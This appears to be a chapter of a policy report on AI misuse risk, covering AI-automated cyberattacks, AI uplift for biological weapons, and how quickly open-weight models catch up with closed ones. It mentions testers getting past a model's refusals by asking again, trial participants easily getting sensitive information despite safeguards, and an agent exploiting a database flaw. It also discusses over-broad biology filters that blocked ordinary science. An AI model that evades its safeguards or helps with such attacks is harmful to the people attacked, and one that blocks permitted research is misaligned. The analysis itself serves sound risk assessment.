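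The regulator's table doesn't show how many of these attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, says only that many are thought to have done so. The number of attacks may also have risen less than the number of reports. If a hacker breaks into a cloud provider, each of its customers may file a report, and a contractor and its client can both report the same leak. By December, news outlets were covering breaches through outsourced services, as in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). But double counting could explain the whole jump only if it had become several times more common within weeks.

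Data leaks already have a heavy tail, like terrorist attacks. Most of the leaks were fairly small, but six of the 2,094 reports each involved more than ten million people. Those six, or 0.3% of the reports, account for at least 60 million of the roughly 260 million records exposed. Many people are counted more than once in that total, which is about twice Japan's population.

In the United States, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. Neither agency published a count, so the American evidence supports the direction of the Japanese figures but not their size. The FBI's *Cyber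 Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes a shift towards largely automated attacks. (The title follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for AI.)

The best-known framework is ARTEX, a free program that criminals have used since at least August. An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, and that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October, but copies were already circulating, as with PGP in the 1990s. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

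### Faster and cheaper, but not new

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) says that none of the weaknesses in these attacks are new, and that best practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen. For example, in an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, which Johnson also describes, the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a flaw that let it slip commands to a database through a web page. Programmers have known how to prevent this kind of flaw since the 1990s.

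The attacks are becoming faster, more persistent and cheaper. In the expected-harm formula, cheap automation raises the number of people who can attack and the number of attempts each can make. The damage from a typical attack stays about the same, so a widespread small harm becomes more widespread. Present tools are easier to detect because they try so many things so quickly, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

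### Why more effort first helps attackers

AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. To see which side gains more when both work harder, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a search for software flaws. A system has N flaws. The attacker looks for A of them and the defender for D, and the attacker can use only a flaw that the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is

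A × (N − D)/N.

The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed a given flaw. If a system has ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first the attacker and defender rarely find the same flaws, so when both search harder, the attacker has more flaws to use. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer to use, because the defender has found so many. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can break through gaps in the defender's line until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole front.

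The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the number found grows in proportion to effort. The first assumption probably overstates attackers' chances today. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. The second overstates defenders' chances, because companies keep releasing new code, much of it now written by AI. Defenders reach the safe end of the table only if they find flaws faster than new code adds them.

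In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender finds it, but a real flaw stays dangerous until every user installs the repair. The safe end is further away than the table suggests, because one flaw can be enough for an attack. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 990, the attacker can still expect to find about ten that the defender has missed, the same number as if each side had found only ten.

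Defenders are finding more flaws. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that the developers of Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology firms were fixing hundreds in a single update. But Johnson attributes some of the autumn's outages in the United States partly to the rush to install these repairs.

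Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so nobody can say whether software as a whole has passed the halfway point. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) also warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from an agent's mistakes. A criminal loses little if an agent crashes the target's computers, while a hospital that runs an agent on its own network could lose its patient records.

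### How much a fourth layer helps

Defenders don't have to find every flaw if an attacker must get past several defences in a row, such as a login check, a filter on incoming data and limits on what each account can do. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a formula for this. If each of n layers fails with probability p, one attempt gets through all of them with probability p^n, and the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

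1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

Suppose there are three layers of defence and each fails one time in ten. A single attempt then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one breach. A fourth layer of the same quality reduces this to about 10%, and a fifth to 1%. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, one more layer cancels the increase. Lohn concludes that small additions to defence can offset exponential growth in attacks.

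This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. When a traditional computer worm tries the same trick 1,000 times, the attempts usually all fail or all succeed, so the chance of a breach stays near 0.1%. AI agents can vary their approach, which makes the attempts closer to independent. In this example, that can raise the chance of a breach up to 63%, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

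The layers also have to fail independently. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses a stolen administrator's password that opens every layer. With three layers, 1,000 attempts now have an 86% chance of producing a breach. A fourth layer reduces that only to 67%, and even a hundred layers would leave it at 63%. The organisation would gain more from protecting the password than from buying another security product.

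Attackers who learn are harder to stop. If a layer stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, the attacker gets through three layers after an average of only 27 failed attempts, and a fourth layer adds nine. The defender therefore has to detect failed attempts and remove the attacker. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers, beating a layer takes 20 attempts on average, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. He puts the chance of any breach at less than 5%.

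That figure is much too optimistic because it assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. A few lucky attackers will get through layer after layer before anyone notices. If luck varies in the way his other assumptions imply, the chance of a breach is about 99%. His broader conclusion still holds, since 22 layers instead of 15 would bring the chance below 5%. But few organisations have 22 defences that fail independently, and improving detection looks more realistic than adding layers while attackers' tools are still noisy.

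### Hospitals, schools and small firms

Large technology companies can afford more layers of defence and can fix flaws quickly. Google has used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and had it fixed before the faulty version was released. AI developers can also give vetted security staff early access to their strongest models, but most organisations have no security team that could use it.

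In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call less prepared organisations "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The NCSC now wants organisations to install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Its finding that good practice would stop nearly all of the attacks is less reassuring because most businesses surveyed lacked these basic measures.

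Murphy and Stone argue that weak defences used to make some economic sense. Intrusions took skilled labour, and there were far more vulnerable organisations than people able to attack them. To take an invented example, suppose a small firm would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack on it has a 1 in 50 chance of success. The attack is worth $400 on average, so a criminal whose time costs $2,000 will leave the firm alone. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $20, the firm and every other firm like it become good targets, even though nothing about them has changed.

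These organisations also lack a strong reason to improve their security before something goes wrong. When a company leaks customers' data, the customers suffer much of the harm. Murphy and Stone note that companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack. Public bodies have tighter budgets, and a school that spends more on its network has less to spend on teachers.

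Weak computer security in health care can be fatal. In June 2024 criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's two phases will therefore probably happen at the same time in different places. A company like Google may be approaching the point where further effort favours the defence, while a dentist's practice has barely started towards it. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth. That may be right for the economy as a whole, but organisations that don't survive the damage will see little of the benefit.

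Small organisations can get better protection by moving their email and records to a large provider, which repairs flaws for all its customers at once. This is probably the best choice for most of them, but as a result thousands now depend on the same company.

### NotPetya and shared software

On 27 June 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that permanently scrambled the data on computers. They hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. Customers trusted the supplier, so the update passed through their defences.

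NotPetya spread by itself inside a network, using a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier and passwords it stole from each computer's memory. It could therefore use passwords from one unpatched computer to infect patched ones. The defences failed together, much as in the example of the administrator's password.

The attack targeted Ukraine but also hit multinational companies with offices there. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall 45,000 computers and lost about $300 million. The drug company Merck put its losses at $870 million. The White House estimated the worldwide total at $10 billion. Economists later traced the damage through supply chains and found that customers of the companies directly hit lost about four times as much profit as those companies did.

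NotPetya cost $10 billion, which is ten times the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk but far less than the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's. It was still a rare large harm compared with ordinary hacking. The FBI's average loss for all online crime is about $21,000 per complaint, so it would take almost half a million complaints to reach the same total. One intrusion became thousands because the victims shared the same software. Small harms that are correlated in this way can also add up to one very bad year.

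Attackers with AI tools have also begun to reach victims through a shared supplier. The FBI's November alert describes an ARTEX attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which led to attempted sign-ins to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. An attempted sign-in may do no damage, and nothing suggests that this attack did nearly as much damage as NotPetya. But it shows that a fairly cheap tool can already reach thousands of victims through one supplier. This is a reason to set stricter security rules for suppliers that many organisations depend on, even where the same rules would be too expensive for each of their customers.

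### Can a cyber attack alone be catastrophic?

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in 2012 that no cyber attack had killed anyone. That is no longer true after the Synnovis case, but the known deaths from decades of hacking are still very few. Staff can usually restore computers from backups, and engineers can often run equipment by hand. When Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, staff drove to the substations and restored power within six hours. Malicious software also doesn't reproduce in people, and a software fix can reach millions of machines in a day.

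Motive is another reason for doubt. Criminals want victims who can pay, and governments that could damage a rival's power grid have reason to fear retaliation. People who would welcome mass death have mostly lacked the skill to carry out a large cyber attack.

Those who expect worse argue that AI could weaken several of these protections. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). According to KBY Technologies, two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, even though the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC tells all organisations to reassess their risk in light of such progress (NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). More than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have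 warned of a "limited window" to prepare (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). Agents that can find new flaws would let a small group attack many systems at once, and engineers can't visit every substation at the same time.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a catastrophe. Measured by financial losses, the case that cyber attacks can be catastrophic is strong. The NotPetya attack caused $10 billion in losses almost by accident, and Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, estimated in 2023 that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. This scenario is not a forecast, but it doesn't require anything physically implausible.

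The case that a cyber attack could kill hundreds of thousands of people is much weaker. Such an attack would probably have to keep electricity or water off across a large region for weeks, for example by destroying large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. No cyber attack has come near this. The main uncertainty is how long recovery would take if many systems failed together and the people repairing them also had no power or working phones. Governments can test this with exercises and prepare for it by stocking spare parts, both of which would also help after a storm.

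## AI assistance with biological weapons

A biological attack could more plausibly cause mass deaths than a cyber attack, so many researchers worry more about biological weapons than about any other misuse of AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some people want to kill very large numbers of others.
2. Most of them have lacked the skill to do it with a pathogen.
3. AI can supply part of that skill.
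4. One successful attack could kill an enormous number of people.

Chan concludes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that small groups without expertise may gain capabilities that once belonged to armies and states. If any premise of this argument is badly wrong, the risk is much smaller.

### Motive and skill

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest evidence for the first premise. Groups like it are very rare. Most terrorists want supporters or concessions, which indiscriminate killing tends to make harder to win, and guns and bombs are easier to use than biological weapons. A few exceptions are enough for the premise to hold, but nobody knows how many there are.

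Records of AI use don't settle the question either. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used its chatbot Claude for risky biological research. Anthropic blocked them. Scientists study dangerous pathogens for many reasons, including vaccine development, so risky questions from experts are weak evidence that they wanted to hurt people.

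The second premise depends on what kind of skill is missing. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, object to treating all laboratory know-how as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They conclude that expert judgement is a real barrier, but that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. Many people are trained in biology; American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022.

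Those graduates are also evidence against the second premise. If so many people have the basic skills and none of them has caused a mass-casualty epidemic, then either the work needs much more than a degree or people with degrees almost never want to cause one. Both are probably true. To the extent that trained people lack the motive, AI matters most when it helps someone who already wants to kill but has no training, which is the case that worries Amodei.

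### How bad would one success be?

COVID-19 shows how many people a new contagious virus can kill, but past biological attacks, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, have killed far fewer. Many known agents don't spread from person to person, and existing immunity, vaccines or treatments would limit the harm from others. So a person who copies a known weapon may be more likely to cause a local disaster than a pandemic, though there are exceptions. The fourth premise is strongest if someone finds or designs an agent worse than the known ones.

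### More capable people or a higher ceiling

AI could therefore increase the risk by letting more people do what experts can already do, or by letting experts do something worse than they can now. The table shows both cases using invented numbers, including a one-in-a-million chance per year that each capable person carries out a successful attack.

| | Capable people | Deaths per attack | Chance of an attack in a year | Chance in ten years | Expected deaths a year |
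|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| Ten times as many people | 10,000 | 1 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| Ten times the severity | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Both | 10,000 | 10 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100,000 |

A tenfold rise in the number of capable people multiplies the yearly chance by almost exactly ten, as long as the chance is small. If 100,000 people already had the capability, the same rise would take the yearly chance from 9.5% to 63%.

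Newcomers may also differ from the people who were capable before. If the 9,000 newcomers succeeded a tenth as often when they tried, the yearly chance would be only 0.19%. If they were also ten times as likely to try, the chance would return to 1.0%. Laboratory trials can help us estimate how often novices succeed, but not how often they would try.

The two effects call for different controls. Filters on public chatbots and checks on DNA orders mostly keep beginners from copying known weapons. They do much less to stop a trained scientist with approved access, such as Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks. A new pathogen also may not match anything in a screening database. A higher ceiling of harm calls for closer oversight of experts, including those a company has vetted, and for defences that work without knowing the pathogen in advance, such as cleaner indoor air.

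Anthropic uses a similar division in its safety policy. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, describes two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

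### What virology tests measure

Much of the evidence for the third premise comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* explains that each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical knowledge that is hard to find through a web search. A person or model gets credit only for picking out every correct statement from a list. With five statements, a random guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

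| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists | 22.1% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI models | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% |

The two Claude scores and the expert score appear in *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. The rows come from different studies, so small gaps between them mean little. Some developers also report scores on a version of the test that is easier to run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 questions (out of 279) that have no images, and warns against reading its results as scores on the full test. On text-only questions, SecureBio found that an unreleased version of one model beat every expert it had tested. When models beat all the experts on a test, the results can't show much about how far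 ahead the models are.

The novices' scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others. In the study, 57 people with little biology experience worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But only ten people did most of the written tests, including the VCT.

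The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were either preventing the models from giving correct answers or failing to ask for them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

AI can now also do much of the computer work in biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts.

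### From a good answer to a working experiment

Virologists who score 22% on the VCT run successful laboratories, where they can look things up, ask a colleague and try again after a failure. The test therefore doesn't measure the ability to get an experiment to work, so a model that scores 57% doesn't have two and a half times an expert's ability in the laboratory.

A test question also leaves out part of the work of solving a real problem, because an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant facts and described them in the right terms. A beginner looking at a failed experiment may not know which detail matters. They also may not recognise a wrong answer, and even Mythos Preview got 43% of the questions wrong.

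Experiments also have many steps, and one bad step can ruin the rest. If a procedure has ten steps and a beginner has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the procedure works about 11% of the time. Modest help can therefore matter a great deal. If AI raised the chance at each step to 90%, the procedure would work about 35% of the time.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned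 off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

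The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing the results, the researchers added a statistical model that combined the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

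So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For an 80% chance, they would have needed more than 300 people in each group. The result is still evidence against a very large effect from those models. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, compared with 12% of the internet group.

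Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn from a video than from text. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The trial was also easier in some ways than an attack would be. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish.

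The trial also affects how to interpret the Forecasting Research Institute survey, in which specialists raised their estimate of the risk fivefold if AI matched top virologists at troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 had met that condition and was one of the models in the trial. If the specialists assumed that matching virologists on a troubleshooting test would translate into success in the laboratory, their increase was probably too large for that generation of models.

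### Why newer models need new trials

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original paper counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. But many had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

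Among participants with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of all 56. Poor laboratory skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and bad advice was a larger one. The people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well with the same plan. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but no new group of novices has used it in that laboratory.

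Trials using written tasks show a similar change over time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies with human participants. Two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. A later trial by Anthropic found that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Zhang and colleagues then found the fourfold gain. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why a null result from 2024 was a poor guide to 2025.

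In a more recent planning trial, described in *Section 2* of the Mythos Preview system card, participants who used that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so a newer model isn't always more helpful. In a separate exercise on catastrophic scenarios, the judges found no plan that both benefited greatly from AI and was likely to succeed.

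Trial results can be out of date by the time they are published. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. But if people dismiss every null result because a newer model has come out, no trial could ever prove them wrong. A fair approach would be to repeat the same trial with more people every year, and to agree beforehand on what result would justify tighter or looser safeguards.

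### Can AI help experts do something worse?

There is less evidence on whether AI raises the ceiling of harm, partly because developers can't safely publish the details. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was much less clear whether Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold than it had been for earlier models. It judged that Mythos 5 had not, but that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, biologists found that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, though it still needed human input.

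OpenAI tried a more direct test for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), two leading experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards and asked it simple, open-ended questions, as an attacker looking for ideas might. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Because the experts deliberately kept their prompts simple, this result is more reassuring about a beginner looking for a new idea than about a specialist who already has one and wants help developing it.

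Another test had GPT-6.2 Astra run a simulated laboratory, designing experiments, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes over several weeks of work on harmless organisms. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. If AI can eventually run automated equipment in a real laboratory, an attacker's lack of practice will matter less, and the Active Site trial will be an even poorer guide.

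### Safeguards and vetted access

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models might soon provide "novice uplift", as Fortune (2025) reported. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. By July 2026 OpenAI applied that label to even the cheapest model in a new family, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

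Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme for defensive work that OpenAI started in May 2026. Approved developers get sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research, for projects such as detecting outbreaks early, modelling epidemics and developing treatments. Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country can apply. OpenAI also gives access to selected public health and biodefence agencies of the United States and its allies. Early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants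 to be able to develop a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

Vetting works well against beginners, who are unlikely to pass without an institution behind them, but less well against skilled users, because the people who pass are the ones best able to use the model for something worse. That risk seems worth taking for work on vaccines and detection, which reduces the damage from natural outbreaks as well as attacks, but the company should therefore monitor approved users too.

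The most common complaint is that safeguards for the public stop too much ordinary science. When Fable 5 detects a sensitive biology question, it passes the question to a weaker model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions that triggered this "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic seems to have accepted the point. In August 2026 it cut biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

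Virologists and toxicologists gain much less from the change, because Anthropic still bars dual-use work in their fields. Some of them are developing vaccines and treatments that would limit an epidemic. How much the safeguards hinder this work depends mainly on how quickly researchers can get approval for the less restricted model, and on whether small laboratories or those in poor countries can get approval at all.

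## How long a restricted AI capability stays restricted

Vetting the users of a model such as Mythos keeps a capability from other people only until they can get it elsewhere. In 2026 that has usually taken months. The length of the delay limits how much anyone can prepare before the capability becomes common.

### How a capability spreads

As computing gets cheaper, running the same model costs less. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from a smaller model, which needs fewer chips to train and run. Smaller models greatly widen access because they work on machines people already own. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models.

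A developer can also learn from a stronger rival through distillation. The developer sends the rival's hosted model a huge number of requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which saves much of the work of producing good answers from scratch. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models.

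A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A developer can copy only the answers the hosted model gives, so safeguards against dangerous requests may also slow the copying of dangerous skills.

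The last step is often a company's decision to publish a model's weights. People who could never have trained the model can then run it the same day. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company wanted to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, but safeguards in open-weight models tend to be weak. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

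### What happens to a $1,000 task

Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) later tested GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. When programmers repair a flaw in the Firefox browser, the repair can appear in public before the update reaches users. The model identified the flaws from these repairs and built attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded against six versions of Firefox, which has more than 200 million users, at roughly $1,000 per version.

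That price will probably fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. The table applies these rates to a task that costs $1,000 today.

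| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $77 | $6 | $0.46 |
| 10-fold | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 5-fold | $200 | $40 | $8 |

Past rates may not hold, and the 13-fold figure is an average of very different rates. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Part of the fall may therefore come from smaller profits or from investors covering losses, neither of which can keep lowering prices forever.

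Benchmark questions are also tidier than real attacks, but hacking tests show a similar fall in cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, on tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and V4-Pro cost 28 cents at its advertised price.

Falling prices matter most for widespread small harms. When an attempt costs $6 instead of $1,000, many more small firms are worth attacking. Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs to succeed only once, can probably find $1,000 already, and would still pay the same for laboratory equipment and materials. For rare large harms, price matters less than when a sufficiently capable model first becomes available without effective safeguards.

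### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers estimate how long a capability stays restricted by measuring how much earlier a closed model (one whose weights its developer keeps private) first performed as well as a given open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison with a general index of AI performance. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

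*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averages the lag on a different general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of that index limited to cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers can't see.

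| What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| General index, best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| The same model on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| General index, best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
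| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The first two rows differ because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The release-day figure is the better guide to how long a given capability stayed restricted. Using it also shortens the October figure for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, who add that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. If Z.ai published the weights at the end of August as planned, people could download a model with roughly April's level of hacking ability after four or five months.

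The gap between public and private benchmarks probably arises because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. A dangerous task in the real world is more like an unseen test, so the longer lag on private benchmarks may be the better estimate for misuse.

Evidence is less clear on whether open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was less far behind in hacking. In CAISI's tests, the model's general ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026.

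A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network without human help if it already has a way in.

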